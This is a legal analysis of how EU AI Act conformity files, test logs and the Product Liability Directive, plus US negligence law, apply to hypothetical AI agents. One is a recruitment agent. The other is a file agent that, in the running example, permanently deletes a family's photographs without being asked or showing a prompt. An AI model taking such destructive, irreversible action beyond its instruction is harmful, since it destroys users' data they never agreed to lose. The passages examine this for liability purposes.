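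Test logs are part of the technical documentation, so the 10-year rule covers them. If the agent rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September, the company may still have the results for all 1,000 invented test applications, but nobody may have the log of hers. Data protection law can also lead to the deletion of logs like hers, because it limits how long companies may hold information about people. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents for systems under its supervision, but this doesn't help if the logs have already been deleted.

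### Who carries out the assessment

An outside assessor under the Act is usually a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. The compliance firm The Art of Service summarises the conformity assessment routes for stand-alone systems and for AI in regulated products as follows.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, credit and the other listed fields apart from biometrics | The provider |
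| Biometric system, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, where such standards do not exist or the provider has not fully applied them | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

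Some product laws let manufacturers who apply harmonised standards do without an outside assessor. If the product includes a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus kept this condition and clarified that including a high-risk AI system in a product does not by itself require an outside assessor. If an AI system is part of such a product and also falls in one of the Act's listed fields, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product law.

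The recruitment agent's maker can assess its own product, even if no standards exist. *Annex VI* prescribes three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the agent meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. None of these steps requires a new test or an outside reviewer. Article 9 still requires testing, but the assessment itself can consist of employees reading documents their colleagues wrote.

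According to the German technical association VDE, the Commission has the power to extend outside assessment to other high-risk systems where the provider has not applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

When a notified body is involved, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires it to examine the quality management system and the technical documentation, and to keep the quality system under surveillance afterwards. The body may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. The Omnibus added a list of codes for the technologies that each body may assess. The list includes "agentic AI" in a category for emerging technologies, so a body that wants to assess agents has to seek approval for that category.

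After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, stating that the system meets the requirements. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. For the recruitment agent, the declaration is the company's own conclusion about its own tests, without the second opinion that a notified body's certificate would add.

### What a harmonised standard presumes

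A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European standards organisations have written at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, if a provider follows one, authorities must presume that the system meets the Act's requirements that the standard covers. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and an authority can rebut it with evidence that the system falls short.

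Following a standard is voluntary. A provider that follows none loses the presumption of conformity, and its technical documentation must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) describes the progress of the standards as of 10 July 2026. The quality management standard was furthest along. Member states had approved it in a formal vote, and publication was due that summer. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still open for public comment, the last of them until 20 August. Drafts on bias and data quality had gone to the Commission, with public consultation expected in September. So no provider could yet claim the presumption of conformity under any of these standards.

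The quality management standard came first, which is awkward because an authority may have to presume only that a recruitment agent's maker who follows it has proper procedures for testing and for correcting mistakes. The authority need not presume that the agent gives women and men the same scores for the same experience. Even a finished risk management standard might require the company to set a limit on wrongful rejections without specifying the limit, which would leave the argument about 2% unresolved.

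### How far a certifier must look behind the paperwork

The best-known ruling on the duties of a notified body is *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), a breast implant case that the EU's Court of Justice decided on 16 February 2017. Elisabeth Schmitt received her implants in Germany in December 2008. In 2010 the French authority found that the manufacturer had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and in 2012 Schmitt had the implants removed. The manufacturer was insolvent, so she claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had assessed the manufacturer's quality system.

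Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

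The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The body has some discretion over how it works, but this is limited because the procedure would be pointless if the body could do nothing despite signs that a device might break the rules. It therefore has "a duty to be alert", and once there is such evidence it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court added that the procedure exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless body must compensate them.

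*Schmitt* interprets an older directive on medical devices, so it does not bind in quite the same way under the AI Act. But the two laws have similar structures, and a court would probably start from the same idea. A notified body assessing an agent that searches a shop's camera footage for known thieves could normally rely on the provider's test logs without repeating every run. It would have to look at the system itself if the test report named version 4.1 but the product was version 4.3, if the report was signed the day before the tests ended, or if the log showed 1,000 runs in the time that 100 would take.

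A certificate is therefore fair evidence that an outsider examined the file and followed up any warning signs it found. It is weak evidence that the file was true, because false documents that are consistent with each other might give no warning. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule for notified bodies. No outside body certifies the recruitment agent, so a public authority may be the first outsider to compare its file with its behaviour.

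### What an authority can demand, and what it can fine

National market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems. If the recruitment agent's maker had also developed the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the agent instead. Under Article 74, an authority can obtain the documentation and the data sets the provider used for training and testing. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient.

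The EU's Omnibus sets out how the AI Office may use its powers. The office can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms, ask staff to explain documents, and order a company to give it access to an AI system. It may also begin with a simple request for information. The company may decline, but any answer must be correct and not misleading.

An authority with access to both the file and the agent can check one against the other. It would first make sure it had the version named in the test report, then run the same 1,000 applications again. If the agent wrongly rejected 15 this time, chance could easily explain the difference from 12, whereas 60 would suggest the report was wrong or something had changed. The authority would then use applications the company had never seen, in case its engineers had adjusted the agent to suit the old ones. It could also submit pairs of applications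 that were identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise such tests when the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone has infringed those rights.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law, gives the maximum fine for companies as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading information. The limit is normally the higher figure, but it is the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Omnibus extended this concession to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €3 million for breaching the requirements and €1 million for misleading the authority. A company outside these size categories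 with the same turnover would face up to €15 million and €7.5 million.

A company that hides a failed test from an authority has still sold a system that failed. If the authority uncovers the deception, it can punish the original breach too, even if misleading the authority looked like the cheaper offence. The AI Office can also impose daily payments on companies it supervises until they hand over what it has ordered them to produce.

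### A complete file, a conforming system and a safe one

A high-risk system needs more than the right documents to meet the requirements, and meeting them does not make it safe in every respect. The signatures contribute something different in each case.

| Claim | What would prove it | What a signature adds |
|---|---|---|
| The file is complete | A comparison of the file with Annex IV, item by item | Part of the proof, because the annex requires signed and dated test reports |
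| The system conforms | Evidence that the version on sale meets each requirement, including test results against suitable thresholds | On the declaration, the provider's formal responsibility for the claim, though no further evidence that it is true |
| The system is safe | Evidence about all the ways it could cause harm in real use | Nothing about the danger itself, but possibly proof that the signer knew of a risk and accepted it |

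One of these claims can be true when another is false. If the company includes an honest, signed report that the agent failed its bias test, the file may be complete even though the agent doesn't conform. An agent may behave well even though nobody signed its test report. A conforming agent will still reject some qualified people, because Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users information. Even a perfect conformity file would contain nothing about the harm an employer causes by using the agent to find staff for a fraudulent business.

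The date on a test report can be more useful as evidence than the signature beside it. If the report is dated 3 March and the company began selling the agent on 1 March, the company did not have that report when it decided to sell. A false date is also easier to expose than a mistaken judgment, because the test software, the email system and the file may all have recorded a different date.

### Agents that change after the assessment

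A conformity file describes a particular version of a system with a particular purpose. An agent can stop matching that description because it relies on models and tools that other companies control, and because customers can give it new kinds of work by typing a request.

The trouble can start before release. Punzi and colleagues worked with staff from an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist of questions for providers of recruitment systems. They argue that a provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to answer some of them because it can't obtain the necessary technical information, yet it remains responsible for the finished system. Their evidence is one scenario, chosen as a hard case, so it doesn't show how often providers get stuck. Still, the recruitment agent's maker would have this problem if Annex IV required it to document the origin of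 the training data and the model's developer refused to reveal it.

The Act tries to close the gap by requiring suppliers of models, tools and services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, breaching this duty can now lead to a fine. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. If the agent uses a free, open-source program to read PDF files, nobody has to tell the company when an update changes how that program handles tables.

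Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* and the European Commission's *Article 43* both state that a "substantial modification" after release requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, seems stricter because it includes a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system or software architecture. The definition is binding, but a court may use the recital to interpret it.

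Suppose the model's developer replaces it with a newer model, and the recruitment agent now wrongly rejects 19 of the 1,000 qualified test applicants. The observed rate of 1.9% is below 2%, but the 95% upper bound has risen to about 2.8%, so the agent fails the threshold in the company's own plan. This is good evidence that the change has affected compliance. If the company had not repeated the test, it could not know this, and its signed report would describe a model that its customers no longer use. The developer may also have withdrawn the old model, in which case an authority could not reproduce the original result.

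A provider can reduce the need for new assessments by planning changes in advance. Annex IV provides for a description of these "pre-determined changes" and for signed test reports that cover them. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act expressly says that such changes are not substantial modifications. A provider that replaces the model would have to rely on the general definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned in the first assessment. An assessor can check an entry such as "we will switch to the next version only if it passes the same 1,000 applications at the same threshold". An authority would probably not accept "we may update the model from time to time", because it contains no condition to check.

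Updates can also end the exemption for agents that went on sale before the high-risk duties begin. If an agent's design changes significantly, those duties apply in full, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). An agent that gets a new model every few months could therefore lose the exemption quickly.

An agent's purpose can change without an update. An employer might buy the file agent to tidy its shared folders, then point it at a folder of job applications and tell it to archive the weak ones. The Act determines a system's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. If the provider advertises an agent for "any office task", it is hard to tell which purpose it should have tested.

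CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, explains that whoever modifies a system or changes its intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider. The employer could therefore become responsible for the conformity assessment. The amended Article 25 would then normally require the file agent's maker to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. The disclosures would include the run in which the agent deleted a folder of pictures. But the maker has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its product into a high-risk system. The employer would then need a full conformity file for software it did not write, with no right under that article to see the maker's test logs.

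## What do the records prove when an agent is said to be defective under EU law?

The family can sue the file agent's maker under the Product Liability Directive even though the maker does not need a conformity file. Liability is strict, so the family must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Article 11 lists the grounds on which a company can escape liability, and taking care is not among them. Test logs would not excuse the company even if they showed 3 million tests without a failure before the agent destroyed the photographs.

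The company's records are still evidence of how safe the agent was, what it did on the family's computer and whether anyone could have discovered the fault earlier.

### Whose product is the agent?

Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover an e-book with bad advice about tidying a hard drive, but it does cover an agent that carries out the advice.

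More than one company may be liable for the same agent. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on an agent someone else built. If the file agent runs on another developer's model and a defect in that model makes the agent defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. The model's developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lies in the agent's design or in the instructions that the agent's maker gave the developer. Its best evidence might be a test log showing that the same model leaves the photographs alone when it has different standing instructions.

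### What makes an agent defective

According to the Directive's recitals, the safety that people have a right to expect is what the public at large may expect, so this family's hopes don't count. Under Article 7, the court must consider all the circumstances, several of which affect a test log's value as evidence.

Whether an agent is defective depends partly on how the company presents it. An advertisement for "safe, hands-free tidying" raises the level of safety expected, and a warning does little to lower it, because warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also matters, and it includes some misuse, such as mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. The company should expect hurried instructions like "get rid of the junk". If its test plan contained only precise instructions, the results don't show that the agent is safe in a home.

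The court also considers other products that people are likely to use with the agent. For example, many families keep their photographs in a folder that a cloud service copies automatically. If the agent deletes the folder, the service may delete its copy too. Tests on computers without such a service would miss this danger.

A court normally judges a product as of the day it went on the market, but if the manufacturer keeps control of it, the court judges it as of the day that control ends. The Directive treats the ability to supply updates as control, so a company that can update the file agent over the internet cannot rely only on a test report from before the launch. But it can release a safer version without conceding that the old one was defective, because Article 7 does not allow a court to find a defect for that reason alone.

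The Directive sets no acceptable failure rate. One wrongful deletion in 200 runs is probably far more than the public would accept from a program for tidying files. If the rate were one in 10 million, the company could argue that nobody expects perfect software. The family could reply that people have a right to expect an agent to ask before it permanently deletes photographs, or at least to put them in the Trash. The defect would then be the missing safeguard, which a court could find from the design documents without knowing the failure rate. If the agent changed its behaviour by learning, the family could also cite the recitals, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that follows.

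A failure rate can nevertheless be strong evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators decided under the old directive. The EU's Court of Justice held that devices from a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal could count as defective, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. The recitals to the new Directive preserve a version of this rule for products from the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a given version of the file agent contains the same code, so one family's successful claim should help the next. But the Court based the rule on the very high safety that people expect from life-sustaining devices, and a court may hesitate to extend it to software that tidies a desktop.

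### What the lost photographs are worth

Besides the loss of private data, Article 6 covers damage to property, death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. The rule is stricter for data, which is excluded if it has any professional use, whereas a laptop used both at home and at work is covered. If the mother sometimes sells prints of her photographs, the company could argue that those files fall outside the Directive.

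The Directive also does not cover pure financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with the bank JPMorgan's position that customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. If the file agent pays the wrong invoice, the family cannot recover the payment under the Directive. If the agent deletes the household's receipts and the family loses a tax refund as a result, the family can probably recover the refund, because the loss results from the destruction of private data.

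Even if the company's records prove every part of the family's claim, the family may receive little money. Someone in the position of Nick Davidov, who got his wife's photographs back through iCloud, may have suffered no material loss if retrieving the files cost nothing. If the files are permanently lost, the amount depends on national law. According to the explanatory notes to the German government's bill to implement the Directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the owner can claim the cost of restoring data even if the owner never has the work done. If restoration is impossible or disproportionately expensive, the owner can receive money only if the data has an economic value, and most family photographs have almost none.

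The company may also argue that the family was at fault for keeping the only copy of its photographs on one disk. Article 13 lets a court reduce the award if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. A runtime log showing that the agent recommended a backup and that the father dismissed the message would support the company's argument.

### How the family obtains the company's logs

The family has to sue before it can use the disclosure rule in Article 9. It might make its claim plausible enough by presenting the instruction it gave the agent, a list of the missing folders, and proof that the agent was running that afternoon. If it does, the court must require the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal.

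Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A request for "everything about the agent" would probably fail. A request for the log of the original 200 runs, the report on the failed run and the signoff document is more likely to succeed. The court must also take trade secrets into account, and it can restrict who sees a document or admit an edited copy.

Raw logs may be useless to the family, so the court can order the company to present them in an accessible form. Under the recitals, disclosure can include documents the company has to create by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. A court might therefore order a table of every test run in which the agent deleted a file it should have kept. It probably could not use this rule to order new tests, because the company does not already have their results.

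The company can also request evidence if it shows why the evidence is needed. It might request a copy of the family's disk, to look for signs of a failing drive, or the complete history of instructions to the agent. If the family refuses, the Directive creates no presumption against the family, though national procedural law may penalise the refusal.

National law also determines how specific a request must be and whether a court can order disclosure from someone who isn't a party to the case, such as the developer of the underlying model. Some countries are writing new disclosure rules while others rely at least partly on existing ones, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the Directive's rules on producing documents go further than current Belgian law.

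### What the court must presume

In the European Union, the presumptions in Article 10 ease the family's burden of proof. To rely on any of them, the family must first prove something else, and the company may rebut the presumption.

| What the court presumes | What the family must first show | A record that could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| A defect, because the company failed to disclose evidence | A plausible claim, and relevant evidence that the company had to disclose and did not | Other reliable test results for the family's version, showing that it was safe |
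| A defect, because the product broke a mandatory safety rule | The breach, and that the rule is meant to protect against the kind of damage the family suffered | Test results showing that the agent was safe despite the breach |
| A defect, because of an obvious malfunction | That an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances or foreseeable use | A runtime log showing that a user saw the folder's name and approved its deletion |
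| That the defect caused the damage | A defect, and damage of a kind that such a defect typically causes | A disk record showing that the drive failed before the agent started |
| A defect, causation or both, because proof is too difficult | Excessive difficulty despite disclosure, and that the defect or causal link is likely | Logs and a repeatable test that point to another cause |

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes during normal use. The file agent is a harder case, because deleting files is part of its job. Its behaviour is obviously wrong only in light of what the user asked for. The malfunction is hard to deny if the log shows the instruction "remove temporary Office files" followed by the deletion of "Pictures/2011", but it isn't obvious if the instruction was "delete what we no longer need". The family may therefore lose its simplest argument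 if the runtime log omits the user's instruction.

The presumption for excessively difficult cases matters most for AI agents. Under the recitals, a case can be complex because it involves machine learning, or because the claimant could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The family must give reasons why proof is excessively difficult, but it need not prove the difficulty or explain how the model works. It then has to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely.

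It is unclear how much lower this standard is than the usual one. The difference could be large in Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced. In Ireland, where a civil claimant only has to show that a fact is more likely than not, "likely" may mean almost the same thing. If so, the presumption would add little there. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties". The Directive does not expressly let states vary that threshold, so the courts may have to decide whether the wording is lawful.

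The presumption applies only if the family still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, which gives the company a reason to produce clear records. If the company hands over a readable log and an engineer can reproduce the deletion, that difficulty may be gone, but the family may then have the proof it needs. If the company delivers millions of lines of raw data without explanation, it strengthens the family's argument that proving the case by ordinary means is too difficult.

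Courts used similar reasoning under the old directive. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), as Mondaq recounts, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm, even without scientific consensus. The new Directive goes further by requiring courts to apply the presumption once the claimant meets its conditions.

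### A fault that nobody could have discovered

Article 11 gives a company the "development risk defence" if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the company knew. A test log that recorded the fault therefore defeats the defence, because the company's own testers discovered it with existing methods. The failed run among the file agent's first 200 is such a record. The defence probably fails even if the company's engineers never understood why the agent deleted the pictures, because a defect can be discovered without being fully explained.

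A company cannot establish the defence by showing that it ran no tests, because that is not evidence of what a good test would have revealed. Clean results help a little, but another team with more realistic test computers might have found the fault. To succeed, the company would need expert evidence that no known method could have exposed the fault, ideally supported by published research from the time and logs of its own attempts with the best methods available. OpenAI's published warning about "clean the folder" would count against the file agent's maker.

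Even a very rare fault may be discoverable. If the agent destroys photographs once in a million tasks, 600 test runs will almost certainly miss the fault, but 3 million independent runs would have a 95% chance of catching it. The defence refers to the state of knowledge, not the cost of testing, so the company probably could not argue that 3 million runs were too expensive.

The defence also becomes harder to maintain over time. Article 11 refers both to the moment a product goes on the market and to the period when it remains under the manufacturer's control. The German government concludes in the notes to its bill that a manufacturer that keeps control must continue to follow scientific developments and, where necessary, repair faults that become discoverable later. If researchers publish a reliable test for the file agent's fault six months after launch, and the company can still send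 updates, its ignorance on launch day will not protect it from liability for an accident a year after launch.

Member states can restrict or exclude this defence. Article 18 lets them keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026, and introduce new ones for specific categories of products where the public interest justifies it. Reed Smith report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it, except for genetically engineered products. The maker of the file agent could therefore raise the defence in Germany but not in Finland.

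### The other defences

A company can also escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. This seldom helps a software company, because the defence is unavailable if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update within the manufacturer's control. If version 2.3 introduces the deletion fault three months after the launch, a clean test log for version 2.1 does not help. A runtime log would help more if it showed that an add-on the company had never approved issued the command. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to an add-on merely by making it technically possible to connect one.

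Compliance with the law is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect, which a signed declaration of conformity does not prove. The company also cannot avoid liability with a clause in its terms of use, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit the injured person's rights under the Directive.

A manufacturer is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This could leave a gap for agents that cause harm during internal tests. A victim might argue that a company has put an agent into service by using it in its own commercial work, but a pure test is less likely to count. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over responsibility for such incidents and over the gaps left by the withdrawn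 AI Liability Directive. EU lawmakers are split over reviving separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The family's claim with full test logs

Suppose the family bought the file agent in Germany in March 2027 and sues there. The agent's runtime log shows that the mother asked it to clear out temporary files, that it deleted "Pictures/2011" at 14:03:07 and that it displayed no prompt. The family can easily make its claim plausible with this log. The court orders disclosure, and the company produces the test plan, the logs of the original 200 runs and the 600 later ones, the test reports and the signoff document with its waiver.

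Most of the family's proof comes from the runtime log. It shows that the agent deleted the photographs without being asked, so the family can rely on the presumption for an obvious malfunction or prove the defect directly. The log also proves causation if the folder was on the disk when the agent started. The test log from the failed run supports the family's case because it shows that the agent had done the same thing before.

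The runtime log records the deletion, and the 600 clean runs that the company will cite cannot disprove it. Strict liability does not depend on whether the company took the problem seriously, which the rewritten instructions may show. The development risk defence fails because of the original failed run. The company is very probably liable, although the award may be small.

If one entry in the log instead showed that the agent had listed "Pictures/2011" by name, explained that the deletion was permanent and waited until the father clicked "Delete", the company could argue that the agent had worked as designed. The family would then have to show that the design itself was unsafe, for example because the list contained 4,000 items and nobody could reasonably have read it.

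### The same claim with no test logs

Now suppose the company never tested the agent and did not design it to keep a runtime log. The family can point only to the missing folder and its own account of the afternoon. It can still ask for disclosure, but Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal. On a natural reading, the company has not failed to disclose evidence if the log never existed, so the court would not presume a defect on that ground.

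The family needs other evidence. A computer expert might find traces on the disk showing that the folder disappeared while the agent was running and that no other program was deleting files. These traces and the mother's evidence about her instruction could be enough to establish an obvious malfunction. If the traces are ambiguous, the family can argue that proof is excessively difficult because the agent kept no record, but it must still show that a defective agent was the likely cause. It may fail if the disk had been reporting errors for weeks. If the disk was healthy and several other customers had lost photographs in the same way, the court may well presume both the defect and the causal link. The company would then have no test results to rebut either presumption and no evidence for the development risk defence.

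If a company has the logs but refuses to disclose them, the court must presume a defect. The presumption does not identify the defect, and causation remains a separate issue. The family would argue that a faulty file agent typically causes the loss of photographs, so the court should presume the causal link as well. The company could object that this second presumption requires an established defect, not a presumed one. The wording leaves room for that objection, but accepting it would reward the company for withholding evidence that might have proved the defect. Under the German government's bill, a defect is presumed on this ground only if the company defies a court order, so ignoring a letter from the family's lawyer would not be enough.

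The Directive does not cover what happens if the company deleted its logs before anyone sued. The logs are no longer at its disposal, so the consequences probably depend on national rules about destroyed evidence. Keeping the logs may be in the company's interest. An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, with a general limit of 10 years from the day the product went on the market. A company that deletes its test logs after two years could face a claim in the ninth year with no test logs for the version the family used.

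### Does a breach of the AI Act prove a defect?

Courts presume that a product is defective if the injured person proves that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. A breach of the AI Act can trigger this presumption. The Act's rules on how a high-risk system behaves, such as those on robustness and human oversight, are the most likely to qualify. For example, if an AI-controlled medical device lacks a stop function that the Act requires, and a nurse cannot halt it before it injures a patient, the breach is clearly linked to the injury.

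The presumption of defectiveness probably also applies to products that lack required logging functions. Recital 46 extends it to a product without the legally required "means to log information about the operation of the product". A high-risk agent that cannot record events automatically would fit that description. A log may not prevent an injury, but without one the victim may be unable to prove what happened. However, the recital concerns the product's ability to keep a log and does not mention a company that deletes entries from a working log too soon.

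It is open to dispute whether a documentation failure is enough to trigger the presumption of defectiveness. Suppose the medical device works as the law requires, but its technical documentation lacks one signed test report. The patient could argue that the Act requires documentation for safety, and that recital 46 already extends the presumption to a requirement about evidence. The company could reply that Article 10 refers to a product that does not comply, whereas the missing report is a fault in the company's file. For an unsigned report, the company has the better argument. Otherwise, one of two identical devices would be presumed defective only because an employee had not signed a report. The patient's argument is stronger if the missing document is the instructions for use, because they can affect how safely people operate the device and Article 7 expressly lists them among the circumstances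 relevant to a defect.

If the court applies the presumption, the company can try to rebut it with test results showing that the device was safe despite the breach. Even if the court doesn't apply it, the missing report may matter because the company will have less evidence to answer the patient's other arguments.

Many breaches of the AI Act will never lead to a claim under the Directive, because they cause damage it doesn't cover. If the recruitment agent breaks the Act's rules and unlawfully rejects a qualified woman, she loses a job and suffers discrimination. Under the recitals, neither pure economic loss nor discrimination is enough by itself for liability. She may have claims under other laws, but she could claim under the Directive only if she also suffered covered damage, such as a medically recognised psychological injury. The two laws overlap much more for medical devices and machinery,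 where a malfunction can injure someone.

The postponement of the high-risk duties also delays this use of the presumption, because a claimant cannot rely on a breach of duties that do not yet apply. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. A breach of this duty would not help the family, because the duty is not meant to prevent the deletion of photographs.

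Injured people can also rely on other safety laws. The recitals to the Directive mention the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products. The file agent's maker would argue that this regulation protects people's health and safety, not their files. A presumption based on a safety breach may therefore be of little use in a claim about lost data, and the family would do better to focus on the malfunction.

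Under Article 7 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product that meets every legal requirement, including those of the AI Act, can still be defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A recall or an order from an authority is relevant evidence of a defect, but under the recitals it does not create a presumption that the product is defective.

### Which countries have the new rules?

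Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. In Reed Smith's late-summer survey, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had prepared draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft. The firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

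Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky reports that the Bundestag passed the new law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989 and expects that it will be unclear when a software fault justifies compensation until the first court decisions. The consultation on Austria's draft ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

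The family could lose its case if its state misses the deadline for writing the Directive into national law. Under general EU law, a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so the family could not simply rely on Articles 9 and 10 against the file agent's maker. A national court must interpret its existing law in line with the Directive as far as it can. It might treat software as a product under the old law, but it would find it much harder to allow compensation for deleted photographs if the national statute covers only injuries and damage to physical property.

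## What do the records prove in negligence and US product cases?

Suppose the file agent's maker also sells it in the United States, and the agent deletes a second family's photographs in California. That family can sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If the court accepts that an AI agent is a product, the family can also claim that its design was defective. The company can use its tests to defend itself against the negligence claim, which it could not do under the EU directive, but the same tests may show that it knew about the danger.

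To succeed in negligence, the family has to prove four things.

| Element | What the family must prove | Records likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm | Advertisements and instructions, which show who the company expected to use the agent and for what |
| Breach | The company did not take that care | The test plan, test logs, test reports, signoff document and waiver |
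| Causation | The lack of care caused the loss | The runtime log, and tests with and without the missing precaution |
| Damage | The family suffered a loss that the law compensates | The list of deleted files and the bill for trying to recover them |

The family could lose on duty or damage before the court considers any test logs. Herbosch explains that software developers generally have a duty to build reliable software and give users adequate instructions. But courts sometimes refuse compensation for purely economic loss in negligence cases, and consistently refuse it in product liability cases. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a duty to avoid causing emotional distress exists only in narrow circumstances. The family will therefore argue that the deleted photographs were property, which is a question of law that evaluation records cannot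 settle.

If the family gets past this obstacle, the main dispute will be about breach. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A danger is foreseeable if a careful company would have anticipated it, whether or not this one did. OpenAI's published warning about "clean the folder" helps to prove that the danger was foreseeable. The log of the failed run and the waiver can prove the stronger point that this company knew of the danger.

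Proof of knowledge can also increase the award. US courts may order punitive damages to punish a defendant that consciously disregarded a serious risk. A waiver with a reason and a repeat test is some evidence that the manager took the risk seriously. A note reading "known issue, ship anyway" would be much worse for the company than no note.

### The Hand formula

The family must also show that the company could have taken a precaution and that leaving it out was unreasonable. The best-known way to judge this comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

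B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so in practice the comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the file agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per task of causing an $800 loss:

P × L = 1/10,000 × $800 = $0.08

A confirmation step that halves the risk saves an average of $0.04 per task. If it costs $0.02, or about five seconds of the user's time at $15 an hour, leaving it out looks careless. Over a million tasks, the step would cost $20,000 and prevent about 50 losses worth $40,000 in total.

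The company's own test log can supply the probability. If it records 10 unrecoverable deletions in 100,000 runs, the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 18 per 100,000. Over that range, the confirmation step is worth 1.9 to 7.4 cents per task, and nearly all of those values are above its cost.

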